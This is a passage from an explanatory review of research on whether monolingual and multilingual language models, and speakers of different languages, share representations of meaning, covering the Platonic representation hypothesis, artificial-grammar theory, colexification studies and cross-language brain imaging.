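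Gröger and colleagues compared vision with language. Nobody has yet published the same calibrated comparison between languages for a large set of monolingual models, although Doshi, Zhou and colleagues found similar neighbourhoods in models trained separately on two artificial languages (*A theory of platonic representations in language models*, 2026).

### How both August studies can be true

Zhou and colleagues conclude that monolingual models converge, while Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a second language changes how a model represents English. These findings are compatible because two models can be much more alike than chance and still differ by more than two runs of the same training. Zhou and colleagues' baseline is shuffled sentence pairs, which show how similar two models would look if they had nothing in common, and translated sentences score far above it. Mukherjee and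 colleagues' baseline is a change of seed, which produces the smallest difference one could expect between two models, and adding a language produces a slightly larger difference.

The studies also measure different parts of the space. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which sentences differ a lot, while retrieval depends only on which sentence is nearest. If "wedding dress" moves from 3 to 5 on one contrast, it will usually still be closest to its own translation. The errors that remain after rotation are easily large enough to include such shifts.

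*Double Trouble* supports this explanation by comparing each concept's 25 nearest neighbours across models. English-only models with different seeds differed on 77.2 per cent of these neighbours, and a bilingual and an English-only model differed on 78.7 per cent, so the second language hardly changed which concepts were close together. The first figure is surprisingly high, but these models learned from at most 100 million tokens, and with so little training data even two English models have quite different fine structure.

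Language also seems to affect the structure of the Goldfish models. The English model trained on 1,000 megabytes was substantially more similar to the English model trained on 100 than to any other language's model at that size. The two English models also drew on much the same sources, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the texts. Training several English and German models, each from a different seed, on texts about the same subjects would show how much of the remaining difference is due to language.

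## Why would different languages produce the same structure?

English and German models trained separately could resemble each other for several reasons. The resemblance is evidence about concepts if it comes from the world or the human mind, but it is mostly a by-product if it comes from how people collect text or design networks.

| what the languages or models have in common | the similarity should persist | the similarity should weaken |
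|---|---|---|
| the world | between texts with no common sources | for things that vary by place, such as the weather |
| bodies and perception | for colour, taste and pain, wherever the authors live | between human text and data from other kinds of senses |
| communicative needs | for whatever every community has to discuss | where communities need different distinctions |
| translated text and reports of the same events | between languages whose texts overlap | when the overlapping texts are gone |
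| network design | even in untrained networks | between different designs |

These causes can act together, and the first three are especially hard to separate. Fire burns everywhere, so words for fire occur near words for heat and smoke in every language. But people write about the fire they can see and feel, and mostly when it matters to them. *Back into Plato's Cave* cites the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each organism inhabits its own *Umwelt*, or perceptual world. A tick's *Umwelt* is made up of differences in temperature, and a bat's is made up of echoes. All human text comes from much the same *Umwelt*, so even a perfect match between languages could reflect human senses as much as the world.

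### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known explanation appeals to the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Here the shadows are the training data. The argument has five steps:

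1. A photograph and a sentence about the same event both derive from that event. Events follow patterns, such as thunder after lightning, and every kind of record inherits them.
2. Fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for one. Predicting the next word of any text amounts to a great many tasks.
3. If there is a best arrangement, a large network is more likely to find it than a small one.
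4. Among solutions that fit the data, deep networks tend towards simple ones, which narrows the choice further.
5. As networks and their training data grow, they should therefore approach the same arrangement, and it should reflect the patterns of events.

For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues could prove the conclusion. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of record has exactly one symbol for each event. A network learns to tell whether two symbols occurred close together or come from random points in the sequence. In the best solution, the dot product of two embeddings equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of their symbols:

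PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose rain makes up 10 per cent of events and umbrellas 5 per cent, and 2 per cent of neighbouring pairs combine the two. By chance, only 0.5 per cent of pairs would combine them, so the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. If English text uses "rain" and "umbrella" for these events and Mandarin text uses "yǔ" and "sǎn", the proportions are the same in both languages, and so is the PMI. This is also true of every other pair. The two tables of dot products then differ at most by a constant, and subtracting each model's average embedding removes it. CKA would be 1, and a rotation would match the spaces exactly.

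Real languages don't meet these conditions, because they don't have one word per event and their speakers don't report the same events equally often. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that records can contain different information. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to express "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. They suggest that the information two records have in common limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did make text embeddings more similar to image embeddings.

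A less obvious difficulty is that an event in the proof, as Huh and colleagues note, can be any variable that indexes the observations, even one with no physical meaning. If English and German news sites publish the same agency stories, the stories can serve as the events and the proof still works. The proof therefore can't show whether models converge because their data describe the same world or because their data come from the same online sources. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, offer a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations, whatever that is. The proof supports this reading much better than it supports a claim about reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models converge to.

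The evidence from colour is also ambiguous. Huh and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that language models trained on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. The researchers got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. A shared world would produce this match, but human perception could also explain it, because cameras record colours in a way that suits human eyes.

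Agreement between text and images is also modest. Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models by the share of near neighbours they had in common, and the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while agreement between models for the same kind of data stayed stable. Text and image models agreed on broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. Two languages have more in common than a text and a photograph, so their models may well agree in finer detail, but this experiment did not compare languages.

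### A theory based on shared grammar

The Platonic hypothesis does not explain why similarity within multilingual models is usually highest in the middle layers. Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on artificial languages. Each sentence starts as a single symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, further rules replace each of those, and the symbols at the bottom are the words. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels.

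A language with two levels is enough to show how this works. In both languages, the upper level allows only two sentences, "cat" followed by "fish" and "dog" followed by "bone". At the lower level, each language has two phrases for every concept and chooses between them at random:

| concept | language A | language B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | ba du, ki po | fe go, ti mu |
| dog | ba po, ki du | fe mu, ti go |
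| fish | lo ne, su ra | vi sa, ho ye |
| bone | lo ra, su ne | vi ye, ho sa |

Suppose a model has read "ba du lo" and must predict the fourth word. The best possible method is belief propagation, which passes probabilities up the tree and back down:

1. **Up.** The belief in a concept is proportional to the sum, over its phrases, of b(first word) × b(second word). Here b is 1 for a word the model has read, 0 for any other word in that position, and the same for all words if the position is still unread. After "ba" alone, "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of ½. After "du", "cat" has a probability of 1.
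2. **Across the top.** "Cat" goes with "fish", so the second concept must be "fish".
3. **Down.** A phrase for "fish" that begins with "lo" ends with "ne".

In language B, "fe go vi" leads to "sa" through the same two concepts. The first and last steps use rules specific to one language, and the middle step uses a shared rule.

This also determines which sentences are close together at each stage. At the beginning, closeness depends on the words, so "ba du lo" is closer to "ba po lo", which is about a dog, than to "ki po lo", which is about a cat. In the middle, "ba du lo" and "ki po lo" are close because they lead to the same beliefs about the concepts. At the end, "ba du lo" is close to "ba po su" because both continue with "ne", although one is about a cat and the other about a dog. Only the middle grouping is the same in both languages, since the first and last depend on phrases that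 the other language doesn't have. If a network carries out these steps in successive layers, similarity between languages must peak in the middle. Even there it won't be perfect, because the network has to retain "lo" to choose "ne".

A tree with L levels takes L − 1 steps up and L steps down. Doshi and colleagues mostly used four levels, 16 symbols per level and four rules per symbol, and trained eight-layer networks on the resulting sentences. To measure similarity, they found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language, then ranked how close that neighbour's translation was to the sentence's own translation in the other language. The score is 2/N times the average rank, where N is the number of sentences. It is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours always match and about 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

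The trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Similarity peaked in the middle layers and was higher when the languages had more levels in common. It also appeared between two networks trained separately, one on each language. With little training data, networks learned only the lower rules and showed hardly any similarity. With more data, they learned the shared levels and the similarity appeared. This may be why the similarity between monolingual models rises with the amount of training text.

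However, the peak is not always in the middle. When every tree has the same shape, a network can do all the downward steps at once instead of gradually, which moves the peak close to the last layer. Some networks did this when the training data contained little or no mixed-language text. Doshi and colleagues argue that this shortcut cannot work for natural languages because their sentences vary in structure, and networks trained on trees of varying shape did show a peak in the middle.

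The results for real monolingual models are mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that CKA between their monolingual models hardly changed from layer to layer. But when they matched sentences with a rotation, accuracy was highest in layers 6 to 8 of 12, reaching 98.1 per cent for English and French. Matching depends on near neighbours, as Doshi and colleagues' measure does, so the matching result is the fairer one to compare with theirs.

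### Similar neighbourhoods and shared coordinates

Two languages can have the same neighbourhoods but different coordinates, as in the earlier toy example, where the French points were a quarter-turn away from the English ones. So a program trained on English embeddings to recognise sentences about cats will also work on French embeddings only if "cat" lies in the same direction in both languages.

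Doshi and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to identify a shared concept from the network's states for language A and then applying it to language B. The classifier did poorly on networks trained without sentences that mixed the two languages, and more training data made little difference. The result changed when they replaced some phrases in each sentence with phrases from the other language (code-switching).

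To continue the mixed sentence "ba du vi" in the small language, a model has to infer "cat" from words of language A and then choose "sa" by a rule of language B. This is easier if the model encodes "cat" the same way for both languages. The number of useful examples is roughly εP, where P is the number of sentences and ε is the share of phrases that come from the other language. If a tenth as many phrases are mixed, the network should therefore need ten times as many sentences, which matched the experiments.

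Real models seem to need less help aligning languages. Shao and colleagues removed the bilingual documents from a model's training text, yet most sentences still had their translation as nearest neighbour, which requires the languages to share coordinates. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a skill transferred between Spanish and English even though the English was written in an invented script, so the two had no pieces of words in common. Shao and colleagues' filters may have missed some mixed-language text. Natural languages may also resemble each other in more detailed ways than these artificial ones, whose lower levels are entirely different.

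### A prediction that held in real models

The theory led to a new prediction. In the small example, the middle state contains both the concept and the leftover word "lo". "Lo" was already present in the previous layer, while the concept is new. Subtracting whatever one can predict from the previous layer should therefore remove much of the language-specific material. If hₖ is the state at layer k and fₖ is the best linear prediction of it from the layer before, the remainder is

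rₖ = hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

Doshi and colleagues call this remainder layerwise novelty and predicted that it would be more similar across languages than the full state. They tested this on translated speeches from the European Parliament. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the remainder was more similar than the full state in most layers, for both English-Romanian and English-Polish pairs. Tests with EuroLLM-9B, German and Finnish generally gave the same result in the middle layers. Simply subtracting the previous layer's state worked less consistently.

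Because the theory was not fitted to this result, the result is good evidence that real models compute shared information in their middle layers while carrying language-specific information along. It doesn't show what the shared information is, which could be the concepts in a speech, its topic, or the conventions of parliamentary debate.

Doshi and colleagues assume that languages have the same upper levels. They built that into the artificial languages and defined translations as sentences with the same upper tree. The theory therefore explains how and where in the network similarity would arise if human languages share concepts, but it does not show that they do. The similarity in real models is evidence that their training texts have some level in common, but that level could also be a common stock of news stories.

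### Could network design be the cause?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, attribute much of the similarity between models to their design. They gave the same 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for untrained versions with random parameters. CKA can be inflated when models have many dimensions, but agreement on near neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They conclude that models start out similar and training makes them less so.

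They also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models converged because they had understood the world, it would be more natural for them to be more alike on the problems they got right, but only mathematics showed that pattern. In the layers after a model had settled on an answer, CKA fell from 0.875 to 0.274. This suggests that models resemble each other more in how they take in a problem than in how they produce an answer.

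But the untrained networks all received the same text. Two problems that share many words are likely to produce similar states in any network of this type, even an untrained one. The figure of 0.864 therefore reflects the shared input as well as the shared design, and is weak evidence about models that receive translations.

Zhou and colleagues' shuffled control comes closer to isolating the effect of design because it changes only which sentences are paired. Most of the similarity disappeared after shuffling. The control is incomplete, though, because even an untrained network might respond to sentence length or to names that also occur in the translation. Running translations through pairs of untrained monolingual models would show how much this matters.

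Two of Zhou and colleagues' other results are hard to explain by the models' similar design without similar training data. Similarity between the models rose when the training text grew from 100 to 1,000 megabytes, although their design and size stayed the same. An internal state from the English model could also make the German model favour a different capital city, which requires both models to have learned facts. Similar design may still make it easier for models to match.

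### A common world or a common internet?

Training data in different languages can be similar because people describe the same world or because they copy and translate the same pages. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues measured how common such translations are. They collected 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages, each with at least one translation elsewhere on the web. These made up 9.4 per cent of the English sentences in the underlying web crawl and 17.5 per cent of the French ones.

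The problem is worse for languages with little text online. Thompson and colleagues found that sentences available in many languages were mostly machine translations. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. The widely translated sentences they traced came largely from low-quality English articles, probably written to earn advertising revenue.

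Checking monolingual training text for foreign words doesn't detect content that it shares with text in other languages. A German page translated from English is entirely in German, so it would pass Zhou and colleagues' check for English text. Two reporters who cover the same football match in different languages also produce related texts without any translation.

Søgaard and colleagues reported failures in word matching between texts from different kinds of source, and *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) reports that differences in subject matter harm translation. These results don't settle the question either, because medical leaflets and parliamentary debates describe different parts of the world as well as having no documents in common. The failures show that the texts need similar subjects, but not that they need the same content.

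To separate the two explanations, researchers could train several monolingual models per language on two kinds of text:

- **Overlapping text** would include translations and reports of the same events.
- **Separate text** would have the same mix of subjects and styles but no translations and no events in common. It could combine everyday conversations with local news from towns that have little to do with each other.

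Researchers would keep the amount of text and the network design the same, then compare the models on new translated sentences, using a calibrated measure and untrained models as a baseline. They would also compare pairs of English models trained on each kind of text, to see how much similarity disappears just because the texts report different events.

If languages share structure because their training text comes from a common internet, models trained on separate text should be only slightly more similar across languages than untrained models. If the cause is a common world, similarity should fall no further than it does between two English models trained on separate text. The second result would not show how much of the structure comes from the world and how much from human senses and needs, since people wrote all the text.

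## What do studies of human speakers show?

Linguists have looked in dictionaries for evidence that speakers of different languages share concepts, and neuroscientists have looked in brain scans.

### One word for two concepts

Languages differ in which meanings they colexify, or express with the same word. Russian has one word for a tree and for wood. French uses "bois" for wood and for a forest, but "arbre" for a tree. Yaqui, an Indigenous language of Mexico and Arizona, has one word for a tree and a forest and another for wood. Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025) describe a large database of colexifications in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*.

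People often extend a word to something similar to what it already means. So if two concepts share a word in many unrelated languages, speakers in many places have probably found them similar. A shared word in a single language is weak evidence of this, because two words can come to sound alike by accident, as the "ear" on a head and the "ear" of a grain plant did in English.

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, applied this reasoning to 81 languages from different families and regions. They chose 22 concepts from the sky and the landscape, such as the sun, fire, water and mountains, because a society's surroundings are especially likely to influence them. The method had three steps:

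1. They looked up every word for a concept in a dictionary that linked the language to a major European one.
2. They translated each word back and noted its other meanings.
3. They linked two meanings whenever one word covered both, and gave the link more weight if several words did so.

Individual languages link meanings in quite different ways. A Lakhota word for the sun also means "moon" and "month". Japanese links the sun to divinity and time, and !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, links it to thirst and daytime. But when Youn and colleagues combined the links from all 81 languages, they found three groups of meanings. One contained meanings related to water, another stone and mountains, and a looser one sky, wind, fire, day and year.

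The researchers then tested whether these groups of concepts depend on where and how people live. They sorted the languages by region, climate, landscape and whether they had a literary tradition, and arranged the concepts in a tree for each set of languages. To compare two trees, they took three concepts at a time and checked which two were closest in each tree. In every tree, for example, "sea" and "salt" were closer to each other than either was to "sun". Any of the three possible pairs could be the closest, so two unrelated trees should disagree about two thirds of the time. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56 per cent of the triples.

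Chance would rarely produce even this much agreement, but 56 per cent is much closer to 67 than to zero. Youn and colleagues found similar disagreement between random samples of the languages and concluded that environment and culture have no significant influence. However, splitting 81 languages into groups leaves few in each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate influence. They also attribute the common structure mainly to human cognition and language use, but the data don't establish this. People everywhere have a reason to connect the sea with salt simply because the sea is salty.

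Some concepts share words far more often than others. "Earth" has hundreds of links and "salt" has only a few. To see whether a handful of unusual languages caused this, Youn and colleagues predicted the number of links for each concept in each language:

expected links = (links of the concept in all languages × links in the language) / all links

The formula predicts that if a tenth of all links involve "earth", a language with 40 links will have about four that do. It fitted well for every concept except the moon, the sun and ashes, so a concept's tendency to share words seems to depend mostly on the concept itself. Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, later mapped the senses of 60 basic words in 61 languages. They found that body parts and movements connect many different areas of meaning.

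Dictionaries also describe every language in European terms. The English "day", for instance, can mean daytime or a period of 24 hours. Youn and colleagues reply that good dictionaries mark such differences. A harder problem is that researchers have to choose the concepts in advance, so a concept that no European language names is unlikely to be included.

### Emotion words

Landscapes may be an easy case, since anyone can point at a mountain. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 families. Persian has one word for grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one word for grief and anxiety. For each language family, the researchers built a network linking emotions that share a word, then divided it into groups of closely linked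 emotions.

To compare two families' groups, they used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which corrects for agreement by chance:

ARI = (b − e) / (m − e)

Here b is the number of pairs of emotions that both families group together, e is the number expected by chance, and m is the average number of pairs that each family groups together. Suppose one family groups anger with hate and fear with grief, while another groups anger, hate and fear together and leaves grief alone. The first family groups two of the six possible pairs and the second groups three, so by chance they should share 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 pair. They share exactly one, anger and hate, so the ARI is 0 although the groupings look partly alike. Identical groupings score 1.

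Jackson and colleagues made the same comparison for colours. They also repeated both comparisons using only groups that matched better than chance, because a sparse network can make the ARI too low.

| average ARI | all groups | groups that match better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| emotions | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| colours | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Emotion words vary a great deal between language families, and more than colour words do. Anxiety is close to fear in Tai-Kadai languages but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic ones. Geographically closer families group emotions more similarly, but the correlation with distance is only −0.26, so distance accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation.

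The colour comparison may overstate the contrast. According to Tjuka and colleagues, earlier versions of the database treated a word like the Vietnamese "xanh", which covers blue and green, as naming one concept instead of two. The database therefore missed some of the best-known variation in colour words, which may have made colours look more uniform than they are. Many of its word lists were also short. Of the 3,156 language varieties in the third version, only 1,674 had words for at least 250 concepts.

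Jackson and colleagues also found that pleasantness and physical arousal were the best predictors of how language families group emotions. They asked 200 people online to rate each emotion on six scales, then measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the groups when they left out one scale. Leaving out pleasantness raised the error score by 323.5 on average, and leaving out arousal raised it by 208.8. No other scale, including dominance and certainty, reached 36. Pleasantness mattered most in 13 of the 19 families in this test, and arousal in the other six. The ratings came from one group of people, not from speakers of each family's languages, so the test assumes that "anger" is about equally unpleasant everywhere. Even so, languages seem to agree on a coarse division of emotions but not on finer ones. The coarse division has exceptions, such as some Austronesian languages that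 use one word for pity and love.

### Comparing whole neighbourhoods of words

Two concepts can be similar even if no language uses the same word for both. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) therefore compared the neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings in the word embeddings of 41 languages, to check whether a word relates to its neighbours in the same way that its translation relates to its own.

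Here is a toy example with three neighbours of "milk":

| similarity of "milk" to | cow | coffee | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| language A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| language B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| language C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The correlation between the first two rows is 0.99, so "milk" has nearly the same neighbourhood in languages A and B. Although a dictionary would give all three languages' words for "milk" as translations of one another, the correlation between A and C is −0.5, perhaps because speakers of C drink milk but make little cheese.

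Words for numbers, quantity and kinship matched best across languages. Words for natural things, common actions and artefacts matched much less well, which is surprising if concepts follow divisions in nature. A cat is the same animal everywhere, but people keep, fear, eat or worship it to different degrees, and these differences affect the surrounding words. Numbers have a tighter system of relations, in which "seven" comes between "six" and "eight" in any language. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan also found better matches between languages whose speakers live near each other, share a history or have similar cultures.

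*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) helps explain why some studies find universality and others diversity. Lewis and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and found that meanings vary less across languages within a domain than between domains. For example, the relations among apples, pears and plums may be much the same everywhere, while the relation of fruit to religion or social status differs.

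Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern in English essays that 38,500 native speakers of these languages wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam. Because everyone used the same vocabulary, nobody had to decide which words are translations of each other. The differences must therefore have come from the writers, although the design can't separate the effect of their native language from that of their culture or schooling.

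They also report that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. That fits poorly with the results for numbers, which are abstract but match well, and artefacts, which are concrete but match less well, unless the tight internal structure of the number system matters more than concreteness. The choice of measure also affects how universal meanings appear. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* compared 1,378 pairs of languages by several methods. The average correlation was about 0.56 when words were described by dimensions from neuroscience, but 0.32 to 0.40 when word distributions were used.

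### What people draw

Two people can use the word "phone" in the same way while one imagines a smartphone and the other a telephone with a cord. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) looks for such differences in 2.6 billion drawings from 236 countries and territories. The drawings came from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw one of 344 things while a neural network tries to recognise it.

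An image model turned each drawing into an embedding, and a clustering program sorted the drawings of each concept into recurring forms. Most concepts had few forms, with a median of two. People drew pizza either whole or as a slice, whereas nearly all doughnuts looked alike.

To see which countries prefer which form, Pera and colleagues computed an odds ratio for each country and form:

odds ratio = (drawings with this form / drawings with other forms, in the country) ÷ (the same ratio everywhere else)

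If 60 of 100 pizzas from one country are slices, compared with 300 of 1,000 elsewhere, the odds ratio is (60/40) ÷ (300/700) = 3.5. Countries count as similar if their ratios are similar across all concepts. Pera and colleagues linked the most similar countries and found clear regional groups, such as South America and the post-Soviet countries.

Pera and colleagues made a second network from words by translating the names of the concepts into each country's main language and comparing their embeddings. They then compared both networks with the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values. The sketch network matched the survey 32 per cent better than the word network. They conclude that words compress cultural variation that drawings preserve.

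The drawings do contain variation that a single word leaves out, but the 32 per cent is weaker evidence about language than it seems. Countries with the same main language get identical word scores, so Australia and the United States are equally similar to Italy in the word network, which could not have reflected any cultural difference between them. The network also used only the names of the concepts, not what people in each country write about them.

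The drawings have limits too. The data contain only drawings that the neural network recognised, and 41.3 per cent come from the United States, so unusual ways of drawing something may be missing. Pera and colleagues also ranked each concept's neighbours by appearance and by the meaning of the word, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.098. By appearance, for example, the closest form to a slice of pizza was a triangle. The low correlation shows that shape differs from meaning, but it is hard to see that difference as a hidden part of anyone's concept of pizza. The finding about touch is unclear as well. According to the study's summary, variation is strongest for things people handle, but according to the results section, drawings of such things form more coherent groups.

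### Universal primes or deep diversity?

Linguists disagree about how much of meaning is universal. Anna Wierzbicka argues that every language can express the same few dozen basic meanings, such as "someone", "want", "good" and "because". She calls them semantic primes and holds that they can define all other words. If she is right, "grief" and its nearest equivalent in another language may differ, but a linguist can state the difference exactly in terms that both languages have.

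Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson take the opposite view of language as a whole. As Zada and colleagues summarise it, they argue that almost every supposedly universal rule has counterexamples among the world's more than 7,000 languages. A linguist who agrees with them would expect words from distant languages to divide up experience differently, and would distrust any list of universals that started from English.

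The studies of word meanings don't settle this dispute. The division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions fits Wierzbicka's primes "good" and "bad", but a prime is supposed to mean exactly the same in every language, and average patterns of shared words can't show that. Variation in neighbourhoods doesn't refute her either, because she expects most words to differ. Evans and Levinson could accept that people share many concepts and still deny that languages share rules. Zada and colleagues similarly argue that languages share meaning because people live in a common world, but say that their results do not support universal properties of language.

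### One story in several languages

Speakers of more than 40 languages use similar brain regions to process language. But a region could do different things for different languages, so we can learn little about meaning from location alone. In a 2012 experiment that Zada and colleagues describe, Honey and colleagues compared the activity itself using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through oxygen in the blood.

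When English speakers who knew no Russian heard a story in Russian, their brain activity matched that of Russian speakers only in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. When each group heard the story in its own language, their activity matched in temporal, frontal and medial parietal regions. The sounds and grammar differed, but both groups understood the story. This is evidence that some brain activity reflects a story's meaning regardless of the language.

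Zada and colleagues used language models to find out what this common activity contains. They first compared three BERT models, one each for English, French and Chinese. They fitted a rotation between the models' embeddings on half the sentences of *The Little Prince* and tested it on the other half. The correlation between matching embeddings was on average 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and 0.154 higher in the later middle layers. The similarity is modest, as one might expect from an average over all 768 dimensions, including those in which sentences hardly vary. It is unlikely to come from copied web pages, at least for French, because the French model learned from Europeana, a collection of mostly historical newspapers.

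They then fitted an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from embeddings:

1. The BERT model for the listener's language computes an embedding x for each piece of the story.
2. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, a program finds weights w that bring the prediction x·w as close as possible to the measured activity y. The usual method, ridge regression, minimises Σ(y − x·w)² + λ‖w‖², where the last term keeps the weights small.
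3. The program fits the weights on eight of the story's nine sections and predicts activity for the ninth.
4. The researchers correlate the prediction with the average activity of other listeners, who heard the story in the same language or in another.

The predictions carried over between languages and worked in nearly the same brain regions as predictions within one language. The correlation between the two brain maps was 0.974. Accuracy was slightly lower across languages, with significant differences in the early auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus, which probably process the sounds of a particular language.

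The researchers compare predictions made from English embeddings with the brain responses of French listeners, linking the two languages only by matching sentences. This comparison uses no French embeddings, so the result does not depend on the English and French models having similar spaces. It shows that the part of an English listener's brain response that English embeddings can predict also occurs in French listeners at the same points in the story.

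In a further test, Zada and colleagues gave one multilingual BERT model machine translations of the story into languages other than the listener's. Translations into Germanic languages best predicted the brain activity of English speakers, and translations into Romance languages best predicted that of French speakers. This pattern may reflect how the model arranges languages more than how brains do. The translations were also all made from English.

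Zada and colleagues also found that sound-based embeddings from Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, predicted activity across languages in the early auditory cortex and some frontal and medial areas. They suggest that languages may share speech sounds and patterns of stress. Successful prediction across languages therefore doesn't prove that listeners share a concept, although the word-based embeddings did better in regions associated with comprehension.

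### Twenty-one languages

Three languages and one children's book are a small sample. Veerakone (2026) reports in *Many languages, one common neural code* that a larger study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference paper on the project, describes two experiments with speakers of 21 languages from seven families.

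In the first experiment, speakers of 12 languages listened to a short passage in their native language. The researchers used embeddings from 20 multilingual models to fit an encoding model on speakers of 11 languages and predict brain activity in speakers of the remaining one. Predictions were better than chance for all 20 models, even across language families. They were best with the models that gave translations of the same sentence the most similar embeddings.

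For the second experiment, De Varda and colleagues used encoding models fitted on earlier data, including brain recordings of English speakers who had read or heard other sentences and stories. These models predicted brain activity in speakers of nine new languages as they listened to passages or read. Unlike in the experiment with *The Little Prince*, participants did not all have to follow the same story. The researchers found that word length and frequency could not explain the result. They also found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds helped, so they attribute the result to meaning.

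Samuel Nastase, who worked on the *Little Prince* study, found a 2025 preprint of this research compelling overall but raised several problems in *Open reviews* (2025):

- Each language had only two or three listeners. The researchers excluded people whose brain activity did not correlate positively with that of others who heard the same language. About a third of the correlations were negative, and Nastase was concerned that the exclusions might have removed two thirds of the original data.
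- All the participants knew English, and the researchers used an English task to choose which parts of each brain to study. This could favour areas that respond alike to English and the native language.
- Encoding models fitted on many languages had more varied training data than those fitted on one, which makes the two kinds of prediction hard to compare.
- The researchers averaged the whole language network, and all the listeners, into a single series of measurements.

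The averaging matters most for the question of concepts, because a single series records only how strongly the network responds at each moment. If "dog" and "Tuesday" produce different patterns of activity but equally strong responses, their averages are the same. The preprint is good evidence that similar kinds of content raise or lower activity in speakers of many languages, but weaker evidence that their brains arrange concepts in the same way. Prediction was also about as good in the right hemisphere (a correlation of 0.34) as in the main language network on the left (0.35). The final publication may address some of these points.

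### Two languages in one brain

Researchers can observe the arrangement of meanings more directly by recording single neurons. *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Cell* that did this in four people who spoke English and Spanish equally well. The participants were having surgery for epilepsy, so surgeons could place electrodes in the hippocampus, a deep brain region important for memory. All four listened to matching stories and podcasts in both languages for about two hours. Two also read 99 pairs of short phrases aloud and held conversations.

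A few neurons responded in the same way to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra", but most did not. A neuron could fire strongly for "dog" but not for "perro". Yet the distances between words, measured across all the recorded neurons, were similar in the two languages. After rotating the English responses, the researchers could predict the response to a Spanish word not used to fit the rotation.

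The quarter-turn between "dog" and "chien" in the earlier toy example shows how both findings can be true. If the two coordinates represent the activity of two neurons relative to their averages, the first neuron is 2 above its average for "dog" and 1 below it for "chien". Its activity is quite different in the two languages, but the distances between words stay the same. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* explains the finding in similar terms.

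Dolan writes that the English map tends to mirror the Spanish one "perfectly", but gives no figure, and a perfect match is hard to believe with noisy recordings. One of the four participants was under general anaesthesia, after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe. English and Spanish are also related, and the participants had learned both by about age five.

Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) extends the evidence to more distant languages. English-Chinese bilinguals read stories in each language during fMRI scans. Their representations of meaning were largely shared, but each language systematically changed the finer details.

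Both studies resemble research on one multilingual model more than research on separate monolingual ones. A bilingual person has one childhood, one set of memories and often one community, so we would expect their two words for "milk" to be related. The studies show how one brain can keep a common arrangement of meanings while telling two languages apart. They don't show whether a monolingual person in Madrid and a monolingual person in Chicago share that arrangement.

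### How much of the agreement is built in?

Listeners to a translated story hear much the same content in every language because professional translators try to preserve the meaning. When the fox appears in *The Little Prince*, listeners who associate foxes with cunning and listeners who associate them with spirits would both react to it. Similar brain activity would then show that both groups understood what was happening, but not that they had the same concept of a fox. Their responses could also be similar because they felt suspense or sadness at the same points in the plot.

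Language models introduce a different bias. Suppose a listener's response to a word is the sum of a part that is common to all languages and a part that belongs to one language:

response = common part + language-specific part + noise

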